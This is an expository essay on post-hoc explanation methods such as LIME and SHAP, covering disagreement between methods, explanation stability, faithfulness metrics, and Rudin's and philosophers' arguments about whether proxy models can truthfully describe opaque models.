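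The choice becomes harder when features are correlated. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have a high income and own a house, and the other half have neither. The bank's model uses only income, and outputs 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. For an applicant with a high income, the output is 0.5 above average, so the Shapley values for income and home ownership must add up to 0.5.

One approach fills in absent features with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. Income then gets a weight of 0.5 and the house gets 0, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use the house. But to get these weights, the program has to query the model about rich tenants and poor homeowners, who don't occur among the applicants. A more complicated model might give strange outputs for such cases, since its training data included none, and the weights would reflect those outputs.

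The other approach uses only values that fit what is already known about the applicant. Knowing about the house is then enough to infer the high income, so income and the house get 0.25 each. The program avoids impossible applicants, but it gives weight to a feature the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, then approximate it in the first to simplify the calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that KernelSHAP is correct only relative to the chosen meaning of "absent".

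Fitting a global proxy to the real applicants does not determine its weights. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or even 10 and −9 for income and the house match the model perfectly on every applicant. Ridge regression would give roughly equal weights, but only because its penalty is lower for them.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Nearly all thought that the sizes of the weights could not be compared between methods. They cared more about which features ranked highest, in which order and with which sign. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

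Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. For a network that classified news articles, they took the 11 most important words from each explanation and counted how many had the same rank in both explanations for each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than 10% did. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely, and their weights for image patches had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, ranked pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

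Some of the milder results are less reassuring than they look. One of the data sets had seven features, and the comparison used the top five from each explanation. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so even the worst possible pair would score 60% on shared features.

Random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or many more than earlier work had recommended. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the opaque one and differ only in the neighbourhood and measure of error they use. They attribute the disagreement to these differences. If they are right, a disagreement over the sign of the weight on "good" would have the same kind of explanation as the difference between −0.11 and +0.05.

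They also prove what they call a "no free lunch theorem". If an explanation fits a model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error a linear model can achieve over all inputs. For example, the narrowest proxy for "not good" matches three texts exactly but is wrong by 0.7 on the empty one. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody cares about.

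Their experiment is more worrying in practice, because it shows that a researcher can favour one group of methods over another simply by choosing the test. They explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then disturbed the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

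In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Unstable explanations and attempts to fix them

Explanations can also vary within a single method. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos distinguish stability (how similar the explanations of one input are under different random draws) from regularity (how similar the explanations of neighbouring inputs are). Poor stability is a defect of the procedure, and drawing more copies usually helps. Explanations with poor regularity may still be correct, because neighbouring inputs sometimes need different explanations. For example, "good" and "not good" differ by one word, but "good" has a positive effect in the first and a negative effect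 in the second.

A narrow kernel increases the random variation because it gives most copies almost no weight, so the few that happen to be close to the input determine the result. In the proof by Mardaoui and Garreau, the number of copies needed grows exponentially as the kernel narrows. A user who narrows the kernel to raise R² may therefore get proxy weights that change from one run to the next. GLIME, one of LIME's successors, reduces the problem by drawing more of its copies close to the input.

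Khadka and colleagues propose a different way to choose the copies. For each of 150 points near the input, their program, ABLE, changes the point slightly until the model assigns it to another class, then changes it back until it returns to the original class. ABLE then fits a linear model to the resulting 300 points, which lie close to the boundary between the classes. The linear model's weights describe what separates the classes near the input, whereas LIME's describe how the probability changes around it.

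To measure stability, they added a little noise to an input and compared the five most important features before and after. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ in one feature score 0.67. Over 18 combinations of data and model, LIME averaged 0.878, GLIME 0.903 and the best version of ABLE 0.932. LIME would get that average if one of the five features changed in a little over a third of the comparisons and none changed in the rest. Some individual scores were much lower. On a network for classifying forest cover, LIME scored 0.311 and GLIME 0.273.

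The gain is smaller for models that one can only query. ABLE's three most stable versions need the model's gradients. The version that only uses queries scored 0.901, slightly below GLIME, and took several seconds per explanation, while GLIME took less than one. ABLE's advantage in R² was much larger, 0.83 to 0.91 against LIME's 0.50, but Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own kind of neighbourhood, so part of the difference may come from the test inputs.

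Making the copies more realistic doesn't necessarily improve stability. CALIME, another method in the comparison, creates copies that preserve estimated causal relations between the features. Its average R² was higher than LIME's, but its stability was only 0.435.

Even perfectly stable weights would not settle which settings to use. The calculation for "not good" uses no random copies, so it always gives the same weights with the same settings, but the weight of "good" is negative at one kernel width and positive at another. An explanation that always named the same five features would also be perfectly stable, but the user would learn nothing about the input from it.

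### Weights and causes

A weight describes how a model's output varies with a feature, which may differ from the feature's effect in the world. Suppose a model predicts lung disease partly from whether a patient carries a lighter. This feature may well have a large positive weight, since smokers carry lighters. Editing the patient's record to remove the lighter lowers the predicted risk, but taking away the actual lighter doesn't improve the patient's lungs.

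The proxy describes the model correctly here, and the model may predict well, but it would be a mistake to read the weight as medical advice. LIME changes the input and records how the model's output changes, so it can show what causes those changes, but it never intervenes on a patient. Even a more accurate proxy would only describe the model, so doctors who want to know what causes the disease need evidence about patients.

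Loan decisions differ in one respect, because the bank acts on the model's output. An applicant whose recorded income rises may therefore get the loan, though this does not show that they will repay it. The weight for income also describes only what happens when everything else stays the same. Someone who earns more by changing jobs has no years at their new employer, and if the model counts those years, the higher income may help them less than its weight suggests.

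## What it is for a proxy to be faithful, and how that is measured

A proxy can describe a model correctly even when the model is wrong about the world. It can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model reaches them. Researchers use "faithful" for more than one of these relations, so a high faithfulness score may mean less than a reader expects.

### Outputs, process and world

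Fidelity is how closely a proxy's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is stricter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call a LIME explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which is fidelity.

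Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights don't describe anything the model did.

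Even a faithful explanation can mislead people about the model's subject. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Salience maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The maps were correct about the networks, since swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the infection. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the networks had learned to tell apart. Their performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung, so only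 someone who knew what radiologists look for could see that the markers were irrelevant.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose two networks score reviews of at most three words, written with a vocabulary of 20 words, and give the same output for all 8,421 possible reviews, counting the empty one. One network has stored a score for each review in a table. The other has a score for each word and reverses the sentiment of a word that follows "not", so that 0.9 for "good" becomes 0.1 for "not good".

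Like the two programs that test whether a number is even, these networks give the same output for every input. LIME therefore computes the same weights and the same R² for both when given the same altered copies of a review. A reader who sees a large negative weight on "not" and concludes that the network reverses sentiment would be right about one network and wrong about the other. Even perfect fidelity would be no evidence for or against that conclusion.

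Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rely on what they call the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Fidelity would measure faithfulness if this were true, but the two review networks are a counterexample. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes a similar objection to tests of the explanations that language models write for their own answers. The paper argues that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the explanation is faithful, because they only examine outputs.

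Some researchers think two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get the same explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes this an axiom, called implementation invariance, which requires a method to assign each feature the same importance in both networks. The paper argues that training can reach different parameters for the same function, depending on where it started, and that such differences are unimportant. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP satisfies the axiom. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers to divide it among the input features, does not.

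LRP shows that access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to add neurons to an image classifier so that their contributions cancel out and the outputs stay the same. One version of LRP then attributes nearly all of the output to parts of the image that have no influence on it. A method that obeyed the axiom would not make this error, but it also couldn't tell the table from the rule. The axiom therefore suits people who want to know which features matter rather than how the network works.

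A proxy can therefore explain "what a model did" only if the phrase means the model's output and how it depends on the input. "Might have done" fits a proxy better, because the two networks would have given the same output for any other review, and a good proxy helps people predict both equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that standard, the same proxy is equally faithful to the table and to the rule.

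The process still matters if someone changes the network. If a developer lowers the score for "good" from 0.9 to 0.8, the output for "not good" rises to 0.2 in the network with the rule but stays at 0.1 in the network with the table. The process also matters when nobody can try every input, as with any real language model. If someone has compared the networks on only 8,000 reviews, the table could contain a wrong score for any of the remaining 421, while the rule's mistakes would follow a pattern. Someone who knows which process is running therefore knows more about the untested reviews than someone who has seen only the matching outputs.

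Real models that agree on answers often respond differently when the input changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They first measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, and the median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.718. When they compared how these values changed after deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time, the median fell to 0.451. Agreement on the answers accounted for part of the higher figure. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the original values was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 among questions with the same correct answer. Comparing the effects of deletions is a stricter test than comparing answers, but it still only compares outputs, and the two review networks would pass it perfectly.

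Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies the process and must be wrong about it somewhere. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and their indirect measures rest on different assumptions.

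### R² on the altered copies

The usual measure for a LIME explanation is the weighted R² on the altered copies, which rises almost automatically as the kernel narrows. LIME computes R² on the same copies it used to fit the proxy's weights, so R² does not measure how well the proxy predicts the model on new ones. The copies are also reviews with words missing, so a proxy that predicts the model well on them may do worse on reviews that people actually write.

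An average can also hide large errors on rare inputs, such as the global proxy's error on "not good". *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses observable features of essays to fit proxies to the scores a language model gives them. The best proxy, a random forest, had an R² between 0.81 and 0.95, which left 5% to 19% of the variance in the scores unexplained. Small linear combinations of features did worse. The paper treats its SHAP values as describing only the part of the scoring that the forest reproduces. If the missing part is concentrated in a few unusual essays, the explanations could be badly wrong for the students who wrote them.

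### Deleting and disturbing features

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes without the top features, and sufficiency is how well the top features reproduce the output on their own. LIME ranks "not" first in "not good". Removing it raises the invented model's output from 0.1 to 0.9, so the explanation scores very well on comprehensiveness. It scores less well on sufficiency, because "not" alone gives 0.4 rather than 0.1.

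The result can depend on the order in which features are removed, which is why Shapley values average over all orders. Deletion tests can also miss the importance of features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to any review that contains "excellent" or "superb". If a review contains both, removing either word alone doesn't change the score, so both would appear unimportant.

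Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, criticise image tests that remove pixels. The score depends on what replaces the pixels as well as on the order of removal. The altered images are also unlike those the network was trained on, so a large change in the output may be a reaction to a strange image and not to the loss of important information. Researchers can retrain the network on the altered images, but this takes a lot of computation and produces a new network, which may rely on different features from the one the explanation described.

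Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, disturbs the features instead of deleting them. For an input x with explanation weights wⱼ, it is

infidelity = average of (Σ dⱼwⱼ − [f(x) − f(x − d)])²

where d is a random disturbance and dⱼ is the part of it that affects feature j. The sum is the change in output that the weights predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. In the rent formula, taking two square metres off a flat lowers the rent by 24 euros. A weight of 12 predicts exactly that, so the infidelity is zero.

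If the disturbances are small, an explanation can get a perfect infidelity score without identifying any of the features the model used. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. If no disturbance moves a feature across a threshold, an explanation that gives every feature a weight of zero has an infidelity of zero, even though the tree used several features to reach its output.

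### Recovering features that a model is known to use

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in 2016 on models whose important features they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions (which convert a weighted sum of features into a probability) and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review. LIME then produced explanations of up to ten words. The researchers measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both data sets. A competing method that removed one word at a time did badly on the trees, because removing a single word often had no effect.

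This test is closer to faithfulness than R² is, because the features a readable model uses are part of its process. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that LIME's explanations are faithful to the models. But recall does not penalise wrong additions. If a tree uses four words and the explanation lists those four and six others, recall is 100%. Recall also does not measure the size or sign of the weights. An explanation that names both words in "not good" has perfect recall, even if it does not show that one reverses the other. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out more generally that two processes can use the same inputs, and give them similar importance, while performing different operations on them.

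We have good reason to doubt that the result extends to complex models. A logistic regression with ten words is already close to a weighted sum of ten words, so LIME had to recover a model of nearly the same form as its own proxy. A large network may use every word in the review and many combinations of words, which a list of ten could not contain. A model that works on word embeddings has no list of important words to compare with the explanation, so Ribeiro and colleagues could not measure recall on the one they used in other experiments, a forest of 1,000 trees. Failure on a ten-word model is strong evidence against an explanation method, but success on one is much weaker evidence that the method works on a model with millions of parameters.

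### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

An explanation that describes how a model uses its features should contain enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested explanations for this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They converted explanations into predictors, fitting only a constant so that a good score could not come from the fitting procedure. They compared the predictors' outputs with the model's on data held back from the explanation method.

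The simplest explanation they tested is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which has a curve for each feature. The size curve's value at 50 square metres is the model's average output when the size of every flat in the data is set to 50. Suppose the average flat has 60 square metres and is 12 minutes from the station, half of the flats have a balcony, and the average rent is 1,000 euros. For a flat of 50 square metres with a balcony, ten minutes from the station, the curves for size, balcony and distance give −120, +40 and +10 euros relative to the average rent. Adding these to 1,000 gives 930 euros, the same as the rent formula.

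Accumulated local effects (ALE) also produce a curve for each feature, but change the feature only within narrow ranges, to avoid unrealistic combinations of feature values. SHAP and LIME do not produce curves, so Selbæk and Hammer made curves from the weights these methods produce. For LIME, they multiplied each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which gives the feature's contribution to one output. They then divided the feature's values into 20 ranges and averaged the contributions in each.

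They used 13 real data sets, 9 artificial ones and four families of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average R² on the real data, measured against the models' predictions. The second column shows the scores after the researchers fitted one coefficient per feature to rescale its curve. The last column shows the scores after they shuffled the values along each unfitted curve.

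| Explanation | Nothing fitted | Curves rescaled | Values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

LIME scored lowest, but its score rose by more than 0.2 when the curves could be rescaled. Selbæk and Hammer blame the ridge penalty, which makes LIME's weights too small. If so, the weights contain much of the right information about the model but understate the effects.

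As a control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves from the model's average output in each range of each feature, without using any explanation. They write that the control scored below every explanation method, but its rescaled R² was 0.781 and LIME's was 0.762. Simple averages of the models' outputs therefore reproduced the models slightly better than LIME's weights did. This is a harsh test for LIME, which is only meant to describe a model near one input. When they instead predicted each new output directly from the nearby LIME proxies, without making curves, the R² fell to 0.463. They used 1,000 copies per explanation and switched off LIME's normal division of numbers into ranges, so its usual settings might give different results.

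### The role of feature dependence

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best additive summary of a model, and whatever it misses is due to interactions. For example, if the four variants of "not good" are equally common, the two words are independent, and the sum of the PDP curves reproduces the invented model with an R² of 0.63. No other additive summary can do better, so a low score may be due to the model's structure and not the explanation method.

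The proof fails when features depend on each other. A PDP then includes outputs for combinations that rarely occur, like the rich tenants and poor homeowners in the loan example. Selbæk and Hammer varied the correlation between features in the artificial data. When the features were independent, rescaling the curves didn't help. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling raised R² by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests. They suspect that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unfamiliar combinations, but they did not test this.

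They conclude that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables. Their own results do not support so low a figure, because rescaling raised the score for PDP on the real data from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%.

Feature dependence also seems to affect which method scores higher. On the five artificial data sets with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP every time, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, SHAP scored higher in 12 of 13 cases, by 0.096 on average. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the ranking "entirely" to feature dependence. The proof makes this plausible, but real and artificial data also differ in other ways, and the comparison cannot rule those out as causes.

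### Metrics that preferred damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one. Random scores would do so half the time.

| Metric | Right when noise was as large as the curve's own variation | Right when values were shuffled | Average over four kinds of damage |
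|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.7% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 96.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 88.7% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.1% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 33.3% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Faithfulness correlation is a deletion test. It replaces random groups of features with their averages and measures whether the output changes most for the groups with the largest total weight. It did about as well as the new metric, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that theirs is better. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It also did well, although an explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score.

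Infidelity detected noise but usually scored the shuffled explanations better than the intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer think it mainly tests the size of the weights, which shuffling leaves largely unchanged. Complexity and sparseness scored the damaged explanation better about two times in three. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate the weight on a few features, and noise tends to concentrate it by inflating a feature at random.

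The result doesn't count against these last two metrics, which were never meant to measure faithfulness, but it shows the danger of reporting them beside fidelity as though a better score on each meant a better explanation. A proxy with three weights is easier to read than one with ten, but it isn't more likely to be faithful. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test may also favour some metrics, because they damaged curves and several of the metrics use weights derived from those curves.

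### High fidelity and poor predictions

A proxy can be faithful to a model and still be a poor summary of the data on which the model was trained. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear proxy to its outputs. The proxy matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, however, the proxy had an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs.

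Unsurprisingly, the regression predicted the costs better than the proxy did, since least squares finds the best linear predictor of its target and only the regression was fitted to the real costs. The size of the gap is harder to explain. Suppose that both linear models are least-squares fits and all the figures come from the same distribution of data. If the variance of the costs is 1, the mean squared error is 0.13 for the network, 0.22 for the regression and 0.33 for the proxy. The regression minus the proxy is then the linear function that best fits the network's errors, and its mean square is 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11. A linear function of the inputs would therefore account for about 85% of the network's mean squared error (0.11 of 0.13).

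That would be a strange network, because its developer could raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98 by fitting a linear regression to its errors and adding the result to its output. Eshbaugh doesn't discuss this implication. The gap may reflect a poorly fitted network or the way he split the data, and a better network might show a much smaller gap. His general point doesn't depend on the gap's size, because fidelity is calculated without the real costs.

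He found a different problem in an experiment on California house prices. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the rest. The proxy's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth, but it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top tenth. Fidelity alone therefore could not show which of the two to trust.

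Oh and Jin argue that even perfect accuracy and perfect faithfulness would not show how the world works. In the X-ray case, tests at new hospitals showed that the networks relied on the markers. But suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones wherever anyone collects data. Tests on the available patients could not distinguish a network that recognises posture from one that recognises the disease, because both would make the same predictions. A faithful explanation would show that a network used posture, but doctors would need other knowledge to decide whether posture was part of the illness or an accident of how staff took the images.

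Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided outside evidence supports them. To find out whether a network relies on the disease or the posture, doctors need a sick patient in the posture of a healthy one. They could look for a ward where staff position everyone the same way, or alter an image to add the disease without changing the posture. Either way, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

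## The argument that a proxy must misdescribe its model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin objects to proxies in general, not only to those with poor fidelity scores. She argues that any proxy worth having must be wrong about its model somewhere, and that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

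### The premises

Rudin's central argument takes only a few sentences and begins "Explanations must be wrong." Its steps are roughly these:

1. A proxy that was completely faithful to what a model computes would be equal to the model.
2. Anyone who had such a proxy could use it in place of the model, which would then be unnecessary.
3. If people still need the model, the proxy must therefore differ from it on some inputs.
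4. Users cannot know for certain whether the explanation in front of them is one of the wrong ones.
5. They therefore cannot know whether to trust the explanation, or the model it explains.

Rudin's example is a proxy that agrees with its model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, so she thinks none of them can be trusted.

The argument gives good reason to believe that a useful proxy differs from its model somewhere. If a sum of six weights gave the same answer as a forest of 500 trees on every possible application, a bank could replace the forest with the sum. (The proxy would still have been worth making, since the bank might never have found those six weights without a forest to imitate.) But the argument doesn't establish how often the two differ, which could be on one application in a million or on one in three. It matters in practice because of the claim that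 users can't tell where the errors are.

### COMPAS and the wrong features

Rudin thinks a more important fault is that a proxy can match a model's outputs while using features that the model doesn't use. Her example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its owner keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear proxy could give race a weight anyway.

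An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 to people with two prior arrests and 0 to people with one or none. In the data, everyone in group A has one prior arrest, while half of group B has none and the other half has two. The model ignores the groups, but the following linear proxy matches it for every person in the data:

risk = −0.5 + 0.5 × (number of prior arrests) + 0.5 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

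If the groups are the same size, the best linear proxy without the group has an R² of only 0.67. Someone choosing between the two proxies by fidelity would pick the one with the false feature.

Anyone who can query the model can discover the mistake by changing a person's group but not their arrests. The proxy's output changes by 0.5 and the model's stays the same. LIME routinely makes such changes because it alters features independently. But a journalist who has only a list of scores for real defendants can't run this test. The COMPAS case is therefore a good reason not to read a proxy fitted to real cases as a list of the model's features. It is a weaker objection to proxies fitted to altered copies of those cases.

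Rudin proposes calling such proxies "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's linear model may well be a fair summary of how COMPAS scores differ between groups, and people could reasonably object to that difference whatever its cause. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) also denies that what AI researchers call explanations are comparable to explanations in science. It argues that we should not need an account of models before we can understand them.

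### Agreement in a small region

An explanation can be true without being equal to the model if it is only about part of the model. A local proxy is meant to match the model only in a small region, and it can be exactly right there even if nobody could read the whole model. For example, a decision tree with 10,000 endpoints might refuse every applicant who earns less than $2,000 a month and has missed two payments. This rule is short and true of everyone it covers, although the full tree would fill a book. Rudin herself accepts that a large logical model can have small explanations.

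LIME doesn't produce rules of this kind, but readers may take its explanations for such rules. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, measured the errors that would result. They trained readable models on three sets of credit data. Each model consisted of several rules, such as "income below 5,000", and refused any applicant who met all the conditions of at least one rule. They then treated the conditions listed in LIME's explanations as rules too, and used them to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. A false positive was an applicant whom LIME's conditions would refuse but the model would approve. The false positive rate was 19.78% on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications from the website Kaggle.

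These figures are less damaging to LIME than they look. A LIME explanation lists conditions that raised or lowered the output in a weighted sum, and does not imply that everyone who meets them will get the same decision. The figures therefore show the error that results from reading it as such a guarantee, a mistake refused applicants could easily make. Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" LIME into the comparison. The models were also readable, so we learn little from the experiment about how LIME performs on opaque models. The Kaggle test set has only 96 applicants, so 3.33% is at most three people.

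Zhong and colleagues' own explanations had a false positive rate of zero, but this follows from their definition. They call an explanation faithful if it includes all the conditions of one of the model's rules, so no approved applicant can match it. The explanation may also include other conditions, so if the rule is "income below 5,000", then "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under" counts as faithful too. A refused applicant who read this would probably think their age had counted against them. Rudin criticised the COMPAS proxy for creating the same kind of false impression about race.

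### Whether users can tell where a proxy is wrong

Rudin's claim that users can't tell which explanations are wrong is too strong for anyone who can query the model. A bank knows its model's decision on each application and can calculate the proxy's, so it can discard the explanation if the two differ. With the 90% proxy, the bank can identify which tenth of its past applications the proxy gets wrong. It can also check a prediction about an altered application by submitting that application to the model. These checks are worthwhile because disagreement can be common. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests from 2019 in which the best method of ranking features only approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse.

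Checking outputs doesn't settle whether the proxy gives the right reasons. Queries can rule out some false reasons, such as the group in the invented risk model, but two models that work differently inside can still give the same answer to every query. The people who most need a correct explanation often can't query the model at all. A refused applicant, for example, depends on the bank to do the checking and report it honestly. A model's owner can also offer a proxy explanation that makes the model look better than it is, so a regulator shouldn't rely only on explanations the owner supplies.

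Rudin also infers that if we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the model. This doesn't follow, because people can have other reasons to trust a model. Most of us trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because it has been right before. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) draws on Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, the philosophical view that a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. But past success is not always enough, as the medical model that relied on patients' ID numbers shows. Without a good explanation, a hospital has one less way to find such a flaw, but that isn't a reason to think the flaw exists.

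### Approximate models in science

Scientists use false models all the time, so a proxy can't be rejected just because it is false somewhere. Beisbart and Räz describe the problem as a dilemma in which an explanation of a large network is either too complicated to use or false. They suggest requiring explanations to be true, but allowing that people can understand a network through simplified models that are not. Someone who knows where a simplified model goes wrong can use it without believing anything false. This proposal won't satisfy philosophers who think understanding something just means knowing a correct explanation of it.

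Mittelstadt and colleagues compare proxies with Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they divide a model's properties into those known to match the thing it represents, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. A proxy is useful to people who know which properties belong to each group. Gilpin and colleagues set a similar condition for showing users a simplified description. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers seldom test proxies well enough to sort their properties this way. They think most current methods will at best produce "locally reliable but globally misleading" explanations.

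The comparison makes proxies look better than they are in one respect. Engineers have had centuries to learn where Newton's laws fail, and those limits are the same for everyone. LIME fits a new proxy to every input, so what a loan officer learns about the limits of one explanation may not apply to the next. But a proxy's limits are much easier to find than a physical theory's, because a few thousand queries may be enough.

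Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, goes further in defending proxies. He considers what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that a proxy probably doesn't provide much understanding because it calculates its output differently from the model and matches it imperfectly. Fleisher rejects this inference. In his view, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causes and can use it. A cause is something that one can change on its own to change the result. LIME changes parts of the input and records the result, so its proxies can contain such information. In one of Fleisher's examples, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. LIME's explanation left out almost everything about how the classifier worked, but it was enough to predict that the classifier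 would fail on other photographs.

This defence works well when a proxy leaves out only things that don't matter. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, describes LIME as removing information about causally unimportant features. But LIME also drops features because its list is full, even if they matter as much as those it includes. Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for people affected by a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, he says, "it had better be true" that their income drove the decision. A proxy that is accurate enough for a developer looking for snow may therefore not be accurate enough for a refused applicant.

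Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact. Physicists can check that this is harmless at low pressure and high temperature by adding terms for the interactions, which hardly change the result. By contrast, a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution used a simplification that did change the result. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

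The proxy for "not good" fails this test. If we add a term for the two words occurring together, the model becomes exactly

0.5 + 0.4 × (good) − 0.1 × (not) − 0.7 × (both)

The weight of "good" has gone from −0.11 to +0.40, so the missing term made a large difference. Sullivan concludes from a qualitative analysis that the leading feature-ranking methods do not meet the standard, and suggests ways to improve them.

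One could reply that the standard depends on the explanation's purpose, which Sullivan's own framework takes into account. A hospital that wants to know whether a model uses patients' ID numbers doesn't need the interactions between the other features. The same proxy could be a good simplification for the hospital and a deceptive one for a patient who wants to know what would change the result. If so, it makes little sense to accept or reject LIME as a whole. Users would have to test each proxy for their own purpose, for example by adding interactions to see whether the weights they care about change.

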